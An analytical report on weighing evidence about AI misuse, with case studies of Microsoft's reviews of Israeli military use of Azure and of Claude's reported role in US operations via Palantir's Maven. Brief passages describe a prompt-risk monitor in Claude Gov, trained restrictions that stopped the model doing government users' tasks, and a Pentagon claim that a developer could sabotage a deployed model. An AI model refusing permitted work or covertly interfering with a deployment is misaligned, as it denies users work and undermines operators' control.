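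Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a witness has a 20% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable witness would support the allegation 20% of the time regardless of the facts. If the allegation is true, the witness supports it with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If it is false, only an unreliable witness would support it, so the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The ratio is 2.25. Starting from a prior of 5%, three such witnesses who agree independently raise the probability to 37%, and five raise it to 75%, even though each was initially more likely to be unreliable than reliable. If the witnesses had no chance of being reliable, the ratio would be 1 and no number of them would change the probability.

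Agreement on an unusual detail is stronger evidence than agreement on a general allegation. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis pointed out in 1946 that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same detailed story, coincidence is a poor explanation. Suppose two of the witnesses name the same project code name, which a witness answering at random would give only 1% of the time. Each witness's likelihood ratio is now 26 instead of 2.25. The detailed story starts out less probable than the general allegation, say 0.25% instead of 5%, but two witnesses raise its probability to 63%, compared with 21% for the general allegation.

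In a 2002 paper on unreliable instruments, Bovens and Hartmann also showed that two matching reports from one source can be stronger evidence than matching reports from two separate sources. With the numbers above, one witness who supports the allegation twice gives a ratio of 7.25, while two witnesses who support it once each give 5.06. This is because someone answering at random would probably contradict themselves, so consistency suggests that they aren't answering at random.

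This model assumes that unreliable sources give random answers, which people with a false story to tell seldom do. The Iraqi engineer whom American intelligence called Curveball supplied almost 100 reports about mobile biological weapons plants, and the CIA eventually judged that he had made them up. A liar can be consistent, and so can someone who sincerely misunderstood what they saw. In allegations of AI misuse, the usual worry is an insider with a grudge or a partial view, so a second interview with the same insider is worth much less than the model implies.

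There is a proof that no measure of coherence, or how well a set of reports hangs together, can by itself always rank the more probable set of reports higher, even when the sources are independent and equally reliable. Investigators therefore still need to ask what each report adds, even when all the reports seem to fit together.

### Grading the source and the information

Working investigators rarely multiply ratios. Intelligence agencies have long used the Admiralty system, which gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its content. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the numbers from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that nobody can judge the source or the content, respectively. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* gives the example of a report marked B2, which comes from a source with a good record and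 fits other reporting but has not been independently confirmed. Cybersecurity analysts use the same grades, and *Admiralty Scale* provides them as machine-readable tags for shared reports.

Analysts must grade the source and the information separately, according to a text of the rules that Dragos submitted to a research group on uncertainty. This protects against the common error of judging information by its source, since a trusted source can pass on a falsehood and a known liar can tell the truth. An analyst who received the report of the Niger deal from a friendly foreign service might reasonably have graded the source B but had no way to judge the information.

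One of the number's two weaknesses is the wording of grade 1. The US Army's version, as reproduced in *Intelligence source and information reliability*, reserves the grade for information "confirmed by independent sources", but the list in *Admiralty Scale* has "confirmed by other sources". Before March 2003 an analyst could have given the Niger deal a 1 under the looser wording, because France was another source.

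The other weakness is that the number depends on what analysts already believe. Under the rules in Dragos, they should mark a report as improbable (5) if it contradicts earlier information or the target's established behaviour, so a true report of something new would often get a 5. Because the number already includes some of the prior, turning the grades into likelihood ratios and combining them with the prior counts that part twice.

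### Likelihood and confidence

American intelligence agencies have a common standard for expressing uncertainty, Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, issued the current version as *Analytic Standards* (2015) and has amended it since. The directive defines "likely" or "probable" as 55–80%, "very likely" as 80–95% and "almost certain" as 95–99%, with matching terms for the lower half of the scale.

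In the invented case, the insider's story and the billing pattern make the allegation "likely". It stays "likely" if a rival newspaper also reports it but there is an even chance that the newspaper copied its story. To write "very likely", the investigator would have to put the chance of copying at about a quarter or less.

Confidence refers to the basis for a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and the analyst's understanding of the topic, whereas likelihood refers to the event itself. ODNI forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An investigator following this rule might write that the company probably monitored its critics, then add in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the case depends on an insider whom only one newspaper has met.

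The people who use these terms disagree about what they mean. According to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, the directive never defined high, moderate and low confidence, agencies adopted different criteria, and analysts seem to default to "moderate". The paper, which ODNI released in 2024, also argued that the scales for likelihood and confidence can't be fully separate. An analyst can sensibly have moderate confidence that one country will probably invade another, but it makes no sense to say that an invasion is almost certain and to have low confidence in that judgment.

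ODNI lists the quantity of source material among the grounds for confidence, but doesn't explain how to count sources that share an origin. Analysts must still describe the strengths and weaknesses of their sources and state any assumption that their argument depends on. An investigator who assumes that two newspapers reported independently should say so, and also say what happens to the conclusion if that assumption is wrong.

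### Open-source investigations and unnamed sources

Much of the evidence about AI misuse comes from public sources such as job advertisements, procurement records, code and social media posts. The usual guide for investigators working with such material is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley. It was written for investigators of war crimes and human rights violations, whose evidence may have to withstand scrutiny in court.

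*Berkeley Protocol* (Fortuna, 2025) lists the protocol's six phases as online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. If a screenshot appeared to show a contractor's staff using a banned model, an investigator would search for other copies, decide whether the image was worth pursuing, and save the page with its address, the time and a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. Before using the image as evidence, the investigator would verify who posted it, whether the file was authentic and whether the content fit other facts. Verification should also expose circular reporting, because a search for the earliest copy may show that ten accounts posted the same picture.

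Journalists have no equivalent of the Berkeley Protocol. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) credits that protocol's contribution but argues that journalists need their own for open-source intelligence (OSINT). It criticises most handbooks for teaching tools, when the difficulty lies in collecting, archiving and analysing the material without error.

The Associated Press's published standards allow reporters to use an unnamed source only if the source is reliable and in a position to know, and only for information, not opinion, that is vital to the story and unavailable on the record. The AP normally wants more than one such source, but makes an exception for an authoritative person who gives so much detail that nobody could reasonably doubt the account. It also tells its journalists to be especially careful with other organisations' stories that rely on unnamed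 sources.

These rules are sensible, but readers can't easily check how well a newspaper has applied them. "Two people familiar with the matter" might be a manager and an engineer who saw different things, or two people who read the same memo. Usually only the reporter knows which. Requiring a second source protects against an insider who invents a story, but much less against a false belief that has spread through an office. Readers should therefore give two unnamed sources less credit than two named ones, and look for any sign of how each source got the information.

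### Competing hypotheses

A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false, but a claim can be false in several ways. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, addressed this problem with the analysis of competing hypotheses, described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists every plausible explanation and the evidence, then judges how well each item of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them, even if it looks impressive. The analyst then tries to disprove explanations and prefers the one with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst checks how much the conclusion depends on one or two items and writes down what future evidence would change it.

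In the invented case, the table might start like this:

| Evidence | The company monitored its critics | The company summarised the news, as its contract allowed | A thief used the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model jumped | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| An insider describes orders to track critics | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| Requests came from the company's offices in working hours | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |

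The jump in use fits every explanation. The investigator gave it a ratio of 5 by comparing misuse only with an ordinary month. If the company had good reason to summarise the news that month, the ratio is close to 1, and the probability of misuse falls from 68% back to about 30%. The investigator would have noticed this by drawing up the table.

Because the method gives every item of evidence its own row, two newspaper stories from one insider look like two objections to the innocent explanations. There is also little evidence that the method makes analysts more accurate. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a task with a known answer. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, the analysts skipped some of the steps, and the method may have made their judgements less consistent. Its most useful part is probably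 the list of alternative explanations, which ODNI also requires in some form.

### Are the numbers just guesses?

An obvious objection to this arithmetic is that no one has counted how often allegations of AI misuse turn out to be true, or how often a newspaper with an insider source gets the story wrong. Writing 68% may therefore make a hunch look like a measurement. Critics have made a similar complaint about intelligence agencies' confidence levels, which they say borrow a tool from statistics and give a false sense of precision, NIU reports. In *R v T* (2010), England's Court of Appeal also objected to an expert's use of a likelihood ratio to evaluate a shoe print without enough reliable data.

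The objection is partly right. In the invented case, the insider's report and the billing pattern together raise the probability to 68% if the prior is 5%, but to only 29% if the prior is 1%, and to 82% if it is 10%. Reporting 68% without that range would be misleading.

Other conclusions hold even if the guesses change a lot, though. Whatever probabilities an investigator gives to the rival newspaper's own reporting, the ratio for its story can't exceed 1/d. The top of the fraction is a probability, so it is at most 1, and the bottom is at least d. If there is an even chance that the rival is copying, its story can at most double the odds, however good its reporters are. So an investigator who knows only that copying is fairly likely can tell that the second story adds little and that it is worth calling its author.

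Investigators who avoid numbers still make guesses. Someone who reads two stories and feels nearly sure has assumed something about how the stories are related, probably without noticing. That assumption is easier to challenge when it is written down as d = 0. Vague words can also hide disagreement, since two editors may both call an allegation "credible" when one means 30% and the other 80%.

There is some evidence that precise probabilities carry information. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed more than 800,000 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them into a few broad categories made them less accurate, especially for the best forecasters. Those forecasters made many predictions and soon learned whether they were right. An investigator of hidden misuse may handle few cases and never learn the truth about some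 of them, so this finding supports using precise numbers in calculations more than reporting them to the nearest percent.

A writer in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, called the directive's bands "prone to miscalculation, misunderstanding, and analyst apathy" and proposed a simpler scale. For a published finding about AI misuse, a word from the existing scale is probably precise enough if the investigator also names the assumption that most affects the choice of word.

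## How did Microsoft check press reports about an Israeli intelligence unit?

Microsoft investigated the Israeli military's use of its cloud service, Azure, twice in 2025 and reached different results. In May it said it had found no evidence that the military was breaking Microsoft's rules. In August journalists reported that an intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, and in September Microsoft switched off some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The dispute is mostly about storage, but the military also bought AI services through Azure, including OpenAI's models.

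### The Associated Press's figures and the first review

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported on internal Microsoft data that its reporters had seen. According to *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), the Israeli military was using Microsoft and OpenAI technology nearly 200 times as much in March 2024 as it had just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. By July 2024 it was storing more than 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes) on Microsoft's servers, about twice as much as before the attack.

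Those figures have many possible explanations, since an army uses more of most resources in wartime. But an Israeli intelligence officer who worked with the systems said the military used Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance, and could then cross-check the results against its own targeting systems. The data showed heavy use of OpenAI models but not which ones.

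OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military, which was Microsoft's customer. As with the Pentagon's tests on Azure, OpenAI probably could not check the officer's account itself.

Microsoft did not comment on the AP's story, but on 15 May it published an unsigned statement (Microsoft, 2025). The company said it had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm, and that together they had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft confirmed that it sold the ministry cloud and AI services, including translation, and that it had given emergency help with rescuing hostages after the October attack.

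Microsoft also said it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defense ministry did on other companies' clouds. It did not say whether anyone had looked at what the ministry kept on Azure. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, noted that Microsoft had not named the outside firm or released the firm's report, and would not say whether it or the firm had consulted the Israeli military. Readers therefore had little basis for judging how thorough the search had been.

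### "A million calls an hour"

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency. They interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the call-storage project to a meeting in late 2021 between the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit on a separate area within Azure. Azure let the unit store the calls of millions of people, up from the tens of thousands of suspects its own servers had room for. Insiders described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

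The documents and the insiders supported different parts of the story. The documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. They also suggested that the unit planned to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including top secret material, and that Microsoft expected hundreds of millions of dollars from the partnership over five years. But the same three outlets had reported earlier in the year that dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, and the journalists could not tell how much of the 11,500 terabytes was Unit 8200's. They compared the total to 200 million hours of audio, which implies a bitrate of about 128 kilobits a second. That is closer to the bitrate of a music file than a phone call, so the comparison conveys scale but doesn't measure the unit's archive.

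Information about what the unit stored and how it used that material came mainly from people. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit's archive had been used to help plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza and was often a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several sources also said the archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft replied that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity, that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians on its services, and that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes. After publication, the Israeli military denied in a second statement that Microsoft was working, or had ever worked, with it "on the storage or processing of data". That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold the ministry cloud and translation services.

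### What the second review examined

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consulting firm. Microsoft said at the outset that its standard terms prohibit storing call data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. It described its relationship with the ministry as a standard commercial one, so there was little doubt that those terms applied.

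The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the ministry's files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that this was a matter of principle, arguing that customers have to be able to trust the company with their data.

That is a reasonable position, but storage records show only who is paying, how much they store and where. They don't show whether the files are phone calls. Staff emails might help if they discussed what the unit was storing, but Microsoft has not published any.

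In the same message, on 25 September, Smith told staff that the review had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". The evidence included information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access".

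He did not name the unit or write that it had broken the terms of service, although many news reports presented this as Microsoft's finding. According to Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services*, the Guardian reported that Microsoft had privately told Israeli officials that the unit had broken the terms. Microsoft's conduct also suggests that it found a breach. It gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, and it has reported no change to the suspension since.

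### What Microsoft confirmed

Microsoft's last statement on the facts, its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, left the September findings unchanged. The table compares the main allegations with what the company has said publicly.

| Allegation | Journalists' evidence | Microsoft's public position |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry stored data on Azure in the Netherlands | Leaked documents | Confirmed, without a volume |
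| The ministry used Microsoft's AI services | Internal data, an intelligence officer | Confirmed, without naming models |
| The user was Unit 8200 | Documents and insiders | "A unit" of the ministry |
| The files were recordings of Palestinians' calls | Mainly insiders | Not confirmed, because nobody opened the files |
| The calls helped to plan airstrikes | Three intelligence sources | Not addressed after the second review |
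| Nadella supported the project | Documents and insiders | Denied in August 2025, not addressed since |

The most important gap for AI is in the second row. Microsoft has never said publicly which AI services it disabled, so outsiders can't tell whether the unit processed the calls with an OpenAI model, one of Microsoft's own transcription tools or something else.

Israeli officials mainly played down the loss. One told the AP that there would be "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*. A senior defence source said much the same to The Jerusalem Post. Since neither is named, they could be the same person.

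Military officials also told Fabian that Unit 8200 had backed up its data before Microsoft cut it off, and so had lost nothing. They meant this to reassure people, but it implies that the unit had data on Azure, which the military had seemed to deny in August. The officials did not say what the data was.

According to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, the Guardian later reported that the unit had kept up to 8,000 terabytes in the Dutch data centre and hurriedly moved it after the August article, possibly to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's summary also mentions the planned transfer but attributes it to "public reporting", so it doesn't independently confirm the press accounts. Microsoft could have checked for the transfer without opening any files, since moving that much data should sharply reduce the ministry's storage use.

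### Are the leak and the company's records one source or two?

The leaked documents and Microsoft's records are close to being one source on how much data there was and where it was stored. Both came from inside Microsoft, and the reviewers may have read some of the same files as the Guardian. The agreement between the documents and the records still makes it very unlikely that the leak was a forgery, the problem that discredited the Niger evidence. It adds little on whether the underlying figures were correct, though a company has good reason to keep accurate records of storage it charges for. The AP's figure of 13,600 terabytes has the same origin, so it isn't a third source.

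The claim that the files were phone calls has better support than the number of documents suggests, because Israeli intelligence insiders could speak from their own work. Six months before the Guardian's article appeared, the AP's officer also described transcribing intercepted calls on Azure. He may have been one of the Guardian's sources too, so the two accounts could partly depend on each other. Even so, someone who searches an archive for work has first-hand knowledge of what it contains.

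The evidence for the airstrike claim is weaker. It comes from three unnamed people, with some support from a remark about targeting systems by the officer quoted by the AP, and no billing record could confirm or refute the claim.

### How independent was the review?

Microsoft chose and paid Covington, set the limits of the inquiry and published a summary of the results instead of the firm's report. Microsoft calls the work an "external investigation" in the summary's title, but also describes it in the text as an "attorney-directed internal investigation". The second description seems more accurate. Microsoft said it picked the firm for its experience with independent investigations and advising on human rights.

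A company's findings against itself can still be credible. The September finding undercut Microsoft's own statement of four months earlier and antagonised an important customer, so Microsoft had little reason to invent it. The omissions from its summary deserve less trust, because they include Nadella's meeting with Sariel and what managers in Israel knew, the subjects on which Microsoft had most to lose.

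Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) published a joint letter with Amnesty International, Access Now and others that questioned the scope of the review and asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities. In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF and four other organisations asked Microsoft to publish its findings. The summary that followed was five pages long. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) noted that the questions of what the ministry had stored and how it had used it remained unanswered.

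### Why did the first review find nothing?

The first review missed this partly because it concentrated on a different question. The public concern in May was whether Microsoft's technology had helped to kill people in Gaza, whereas the Guardian alleged a specific kind of storage by a specific unit in a specific country. Microsoft called the new allegations "additional and precise". But the first review had also cleared the ministry of breaking the terms of service, which was a much broader claim, and the AP had already reported that the military was using Azure to process intercepted calls. According to SecurityWeek, the AP's internal data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, so Microsoft had the leads it needed in its own accounts.

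The more serious explanation is that some of the people Microsoft interviewed may have concealed information. Within days of the August article, the Guardian reported that the May finding had rested on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel, and that senior executives now doubted those assurances. Arab News' *Microsoft investigates ties with IDF after investigation reveals mass surveillance program* (2025) relayed the report and added that several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had said online that they had served in it or were reservists. *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that executives were concerned that some staff might have concealed information when questioned.

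If the staff closest to the project would have given the same assurances whether or not the unit was storing calls, those assurances were not evidence either way, and interviewing dozens of employees did not help settle the question.

Deliberate concealment is only one possible explanation. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Microsoft's Israeli executives were "not supposed to be told exactly what it is", although he thought anyone could work it out. Some staff may also have held Israeli security clearances that restricted what they could tell headquarters. Microsoft has since decided to review how it manages such clearances, which is consistent with such restrictions but would also be a sensible response to deliberate concealment.

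Later events suggest that Microsoft came to distrust its Israeli office. The National (2026) reported that in May 2026 Microsoft announced that the office's general manager, Alon Haimovich, would be "stepping down", and praised the growth of the business under him. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported instead that investigators from headquarters had travelled to Israel and summoned Haimovich over a claim that local management had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the office's governance department had also left. Microsoft declined to comment on the Globes account, and nobody has published evidence that Haimovich himself hid anything.

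Globes reported that Microsoft France would run the Israeli office for the time being, but company sources rejected this, according to Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*. A month later, *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, repeated the French arrangement as fact. It also concluded that the first review had cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". That may well be right, but the institute was interpreting the press reports and had no separate evidence.

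### The five follow-up steps

Microsoft's final summary carries no date. Microsoft released it on Thursday 4 June 2026, according to Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. In it Microsoft committed itself to five steps, based on Covington's suggestions and its own ideas:

1. Strengthen the checks it makes before signing contracts related to national security.
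2. Review how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
3. Periodically review its policies on acceptable use and national security, and how it applies them when a project or the political situation changes.
4. Give employees more guidance on what customers may do with its products, and on when to refer a question upwards.
5. Give employees more ways to raise concerns about how Microsoft develops or deploys its technology.

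The fifth step was already under way. On 5 November 2025 Smith had announced "Trusted Technology Review", a new section of the Integrity Portal, the company's internal reporting site. GeekWire published his message in full. Employees can use the new section to report suspected breaches of Microsoft's policies on its technology anonymously, and the company's rule against retaliation applies. Microsoft's Trusted Technology group follows up the reports. The annual staff training for the 2027 financial year will cover the portal.

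The portal addresses a real weakness, since some of the people who knew about the project spoke to journalists rather than to Microsoft. It would help an engineer who has doubts but fears losing their job. It would be less useful for employees who sympathise with the customer or whose clearance forbids them to describe the work, and for them the second step matters more. None of the five steps lets Microsoft look at a customer's content, so the company would still depend on insiders or journalists to learn what a similar archive contained.

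Outside pressure on Microsoft has had mixed results. In December 2025, shareholders rejected a proposal that would have required the company to assess how well its human rights checks work, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*.

Microsoft still does business with Israel's defence ministry, though the relationship may be shrinking. Globes reported in May 2026 that Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and that both sides wanted to renew the ministry's contract on a smaller scale at the end of the year. In September the news site Middle East Eye found a Microsoft contract in an Israeli finance ministry report, according to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide*. The defence ministry had agreed in 2024 to pay about $125 million for software licences until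 2027. That end date doesn't match the renewal date Globes gave, so this could be a separate agreement, or one of the dates could be wrong. The records did not show which software the contract covers or which units use it.

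## What has been established about Claude's use in US military operations?

When journalists wrote about Unit 8200, Microsoft could search its own emails and billing records. Anthropic has much less evidence of how the US military uses Claude, because the military gets the model through contractors and runs it on classified networks. The January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the war on Iran that began on 28 February both raised the question of what Claude had done on those networks.

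The contractor in both cases is Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It announced in November 2024 that it would build Claude into that software.

### The Maduro raid

US forces seized Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and bombed several sites in the city. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the operation, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The Journal's article, as republished by To Vima (2026), attributed this to "people familiar with the matter", without giving their number or employers. The Pentagon declined to comment, Palantir did not immediately respond, and Anthropic said it could not comment on any specific operation. Reuters relayed the Journal's report the same day but said it could not immediately verify it.

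Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cites two people who said the military had used Claude during the operation itself, not just while preparing for it. The detail about timing suggests that Axios did some reporting of its own, though its sources could have been the same people who spoke to the Journal. Axios could not confirm what Claude had done or whether Palantir's software was involved.

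Some retellings of the Wall Street Journal's article claimed more than it did. Small Wars Journal's summary, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026), said the mission included "AI-enabled targeting" that helped with the bombing. The republished Wall Street Journal article mentions Claude and the bombing but doesn't say that Claude helped with it.

Better evidence came from a named official, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Discussing the raid on a podcast on 6 March, he recalled worrying "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in "the next fight like this one" (Fortune, 2026). That worry makes little sense unless the military had relied on Claude in the raid. Michael was in a position to know. He was also defending sanctions against Anthropic, which may have biased his account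 of the company's motives but gave him no obvious reason to invent the military's use of Claude.

The military therefore almost certainly used Claude in the raid, but what it used Claude for is a matter of guesswork. Axios noted that the military had previously used the model to analyse satellite images and intelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the Pentagon's uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Any of these could have contributed to the raid, as could routine tasks such as summarising documents.

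### What did Anthropic ask Palantir?

In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official said an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the military had used Claude in the raid. The official said the question implied disapproval, "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot". Anthropic's spokesperson denied this, saying the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

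The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The denial does not rule out that someone at Anthropic asked Palantir a question during a technical discussion, and Anthropic later described the inquiry as routine, according to Fortune. So by March both sides seem to have accepted that someone at Anthropic had asked something, but they disagreed about what the person meant by it.

The evidence of disapproval probably all comes from one listener. *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) relayed a report in The Hill that the Palantir executive had taken the question as disapproval and passed the details to the Pentagon. If so, the senior official and Michael, who may be the same person, were both repeating that executive's impression. The Associated Press accepts information from unnamed sources but not opinion. The official's remark is closer to opinion, because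 it describes the tone of a conversation that the official apparently did not take part in.

Court papers later narrowed the dispute. In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned" a use of their technology during active military operations. In a declaration two weeks later, he described a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found nothing in the Pentagon's record showing whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job, had moral or legal concerns, or meant something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection before the Pentagon acted against the company.

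The federal appeals court in Washington described the episode differently in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority wrote that a dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's contractual bans covered an "ongoing overseas military operation". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* quotes the majority as also describing "alarm" at the Pentagon and its prime contractor. Press accounts say the question arose after the raid, so the judges either used "ongoing" loosely or meant something broader than the raid. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, says the operation's identity comes from media reports that Anthropic itself put in the record. The ruling therefore doesn't independently confirm that Claude had a part in the raid.

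A commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, argued that anyone at Anthropic who heard President Trump and General Dan Caine describe the raid in public would have had good reason to ask about Claude. That seems right, because a developer that can't see how a partner's customer uses its model has to ask the partner. In this case Palantir reported the question to the customer, which treated it as a threat, and other developers will have noticed. None of these accounts gives Palantir's answer to the question.

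### What the lawsuits revealed about visibility

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was having the company designated a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on Michael's memo, which argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic sued, and to rebut the memo it had to explain what access it had.

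Anthropic employees told the California court that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. The military mostly uses Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. A monitor in Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and can enforce its usage policy only through the contract.

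This testimony served Anthropic's interests, since having less access weakened the case for calling the company a saboteur. It still deserves a good deal of trust, because the Pentagon ran the systems and had good reason to look for a back door, but offered no evidence of one. By the summer, the Pentagon had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model.

On 27 August the California court ruled the designation unlawful. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel exclusion under a different statute by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked it to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The two courts don't seem to disagree about visibility. The appeals judges emphasised the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government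 users. These restrictions don't depend on Anthropic being able to see how the model is used.

The court record also changes how two earlier statements should be read. In February Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company worked closely with partners "to ensure compliance", and a source told Axios that the company was confident the military had complied with its policy in every case. That confidence can't have come from logs and presumably rested on the contract and on what Palantir and the Pentagon had told Anthropic, so it is not independent evidence that the military complied.

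### Claude in the war on Iran

Within days of the first strikes on Iran, the Washington Post and the Guardian reported that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for military intelligence and targeting. The Post reported that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. The Guardian reported that the system also recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. Only hours before the bombing began, Trump had ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to do so.

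These descriptions are of Maven, and Claude is only one part of it. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported on 4 March that, according to two people, Palantir had built several of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Software written with Claude Code doesn't necessarily run Claude, but one of the two people said that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another AI model, which suggests that Maven did run it. Reuters could not determine whether the military had used Maven in the Iran strikes or in the Maduro raid.

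The Croatian newspaper Večernji list, relaying an article in Wired, noted that neither company had explained in detail how the military uses Claude or on which platforms. According to its article *Pentagon razvija novi sustav koji bi mogao promijeniti način vođenja ratova* ("The Pentagon is developing a new system that could change how wars are fought"), Maven uses computer vision, a different kind of AI from Claude, to recognise vehicles and equipment in satellite images. Claude might instead be the model behind a chat assistant. In one demonstration, an analyst used such an assistant to find an enemy unit in satellite images, considered three ways of attacking it and sent a proposal to a commander.

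By June, Bloomberg was stating as fact that US Central Command, which runs the operations against Iran, had used Maven with Claude and other AI tools to help generate "points of interest" and speed up decisions (Manson and Chang, *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*). Several news organisations have now reported Claude's presence in Maven, and Amodei didn't dispute it when Bloomberg interviewed him. Claude's presence is therefore well supported, but the reports don't separate what Claude did from what Maven's other software did.

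### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school near a military compound in Minab, southern Iran. Bloomberg gave an estimate of 120 children killed, and Iranian state media put the total dead at 165. As of June, the Pentagon was investigating and had not publicly accepted responsibility.

When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part, he said, "We don't know exactly how these models were used," and added that Anthropic had no access. He also said that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, though he couldn't have known this from observation. He seems to have reasoned that the policy requires a human to make the final decision and that the military works that way, but he said only that he thought the principle "was obeyed here".

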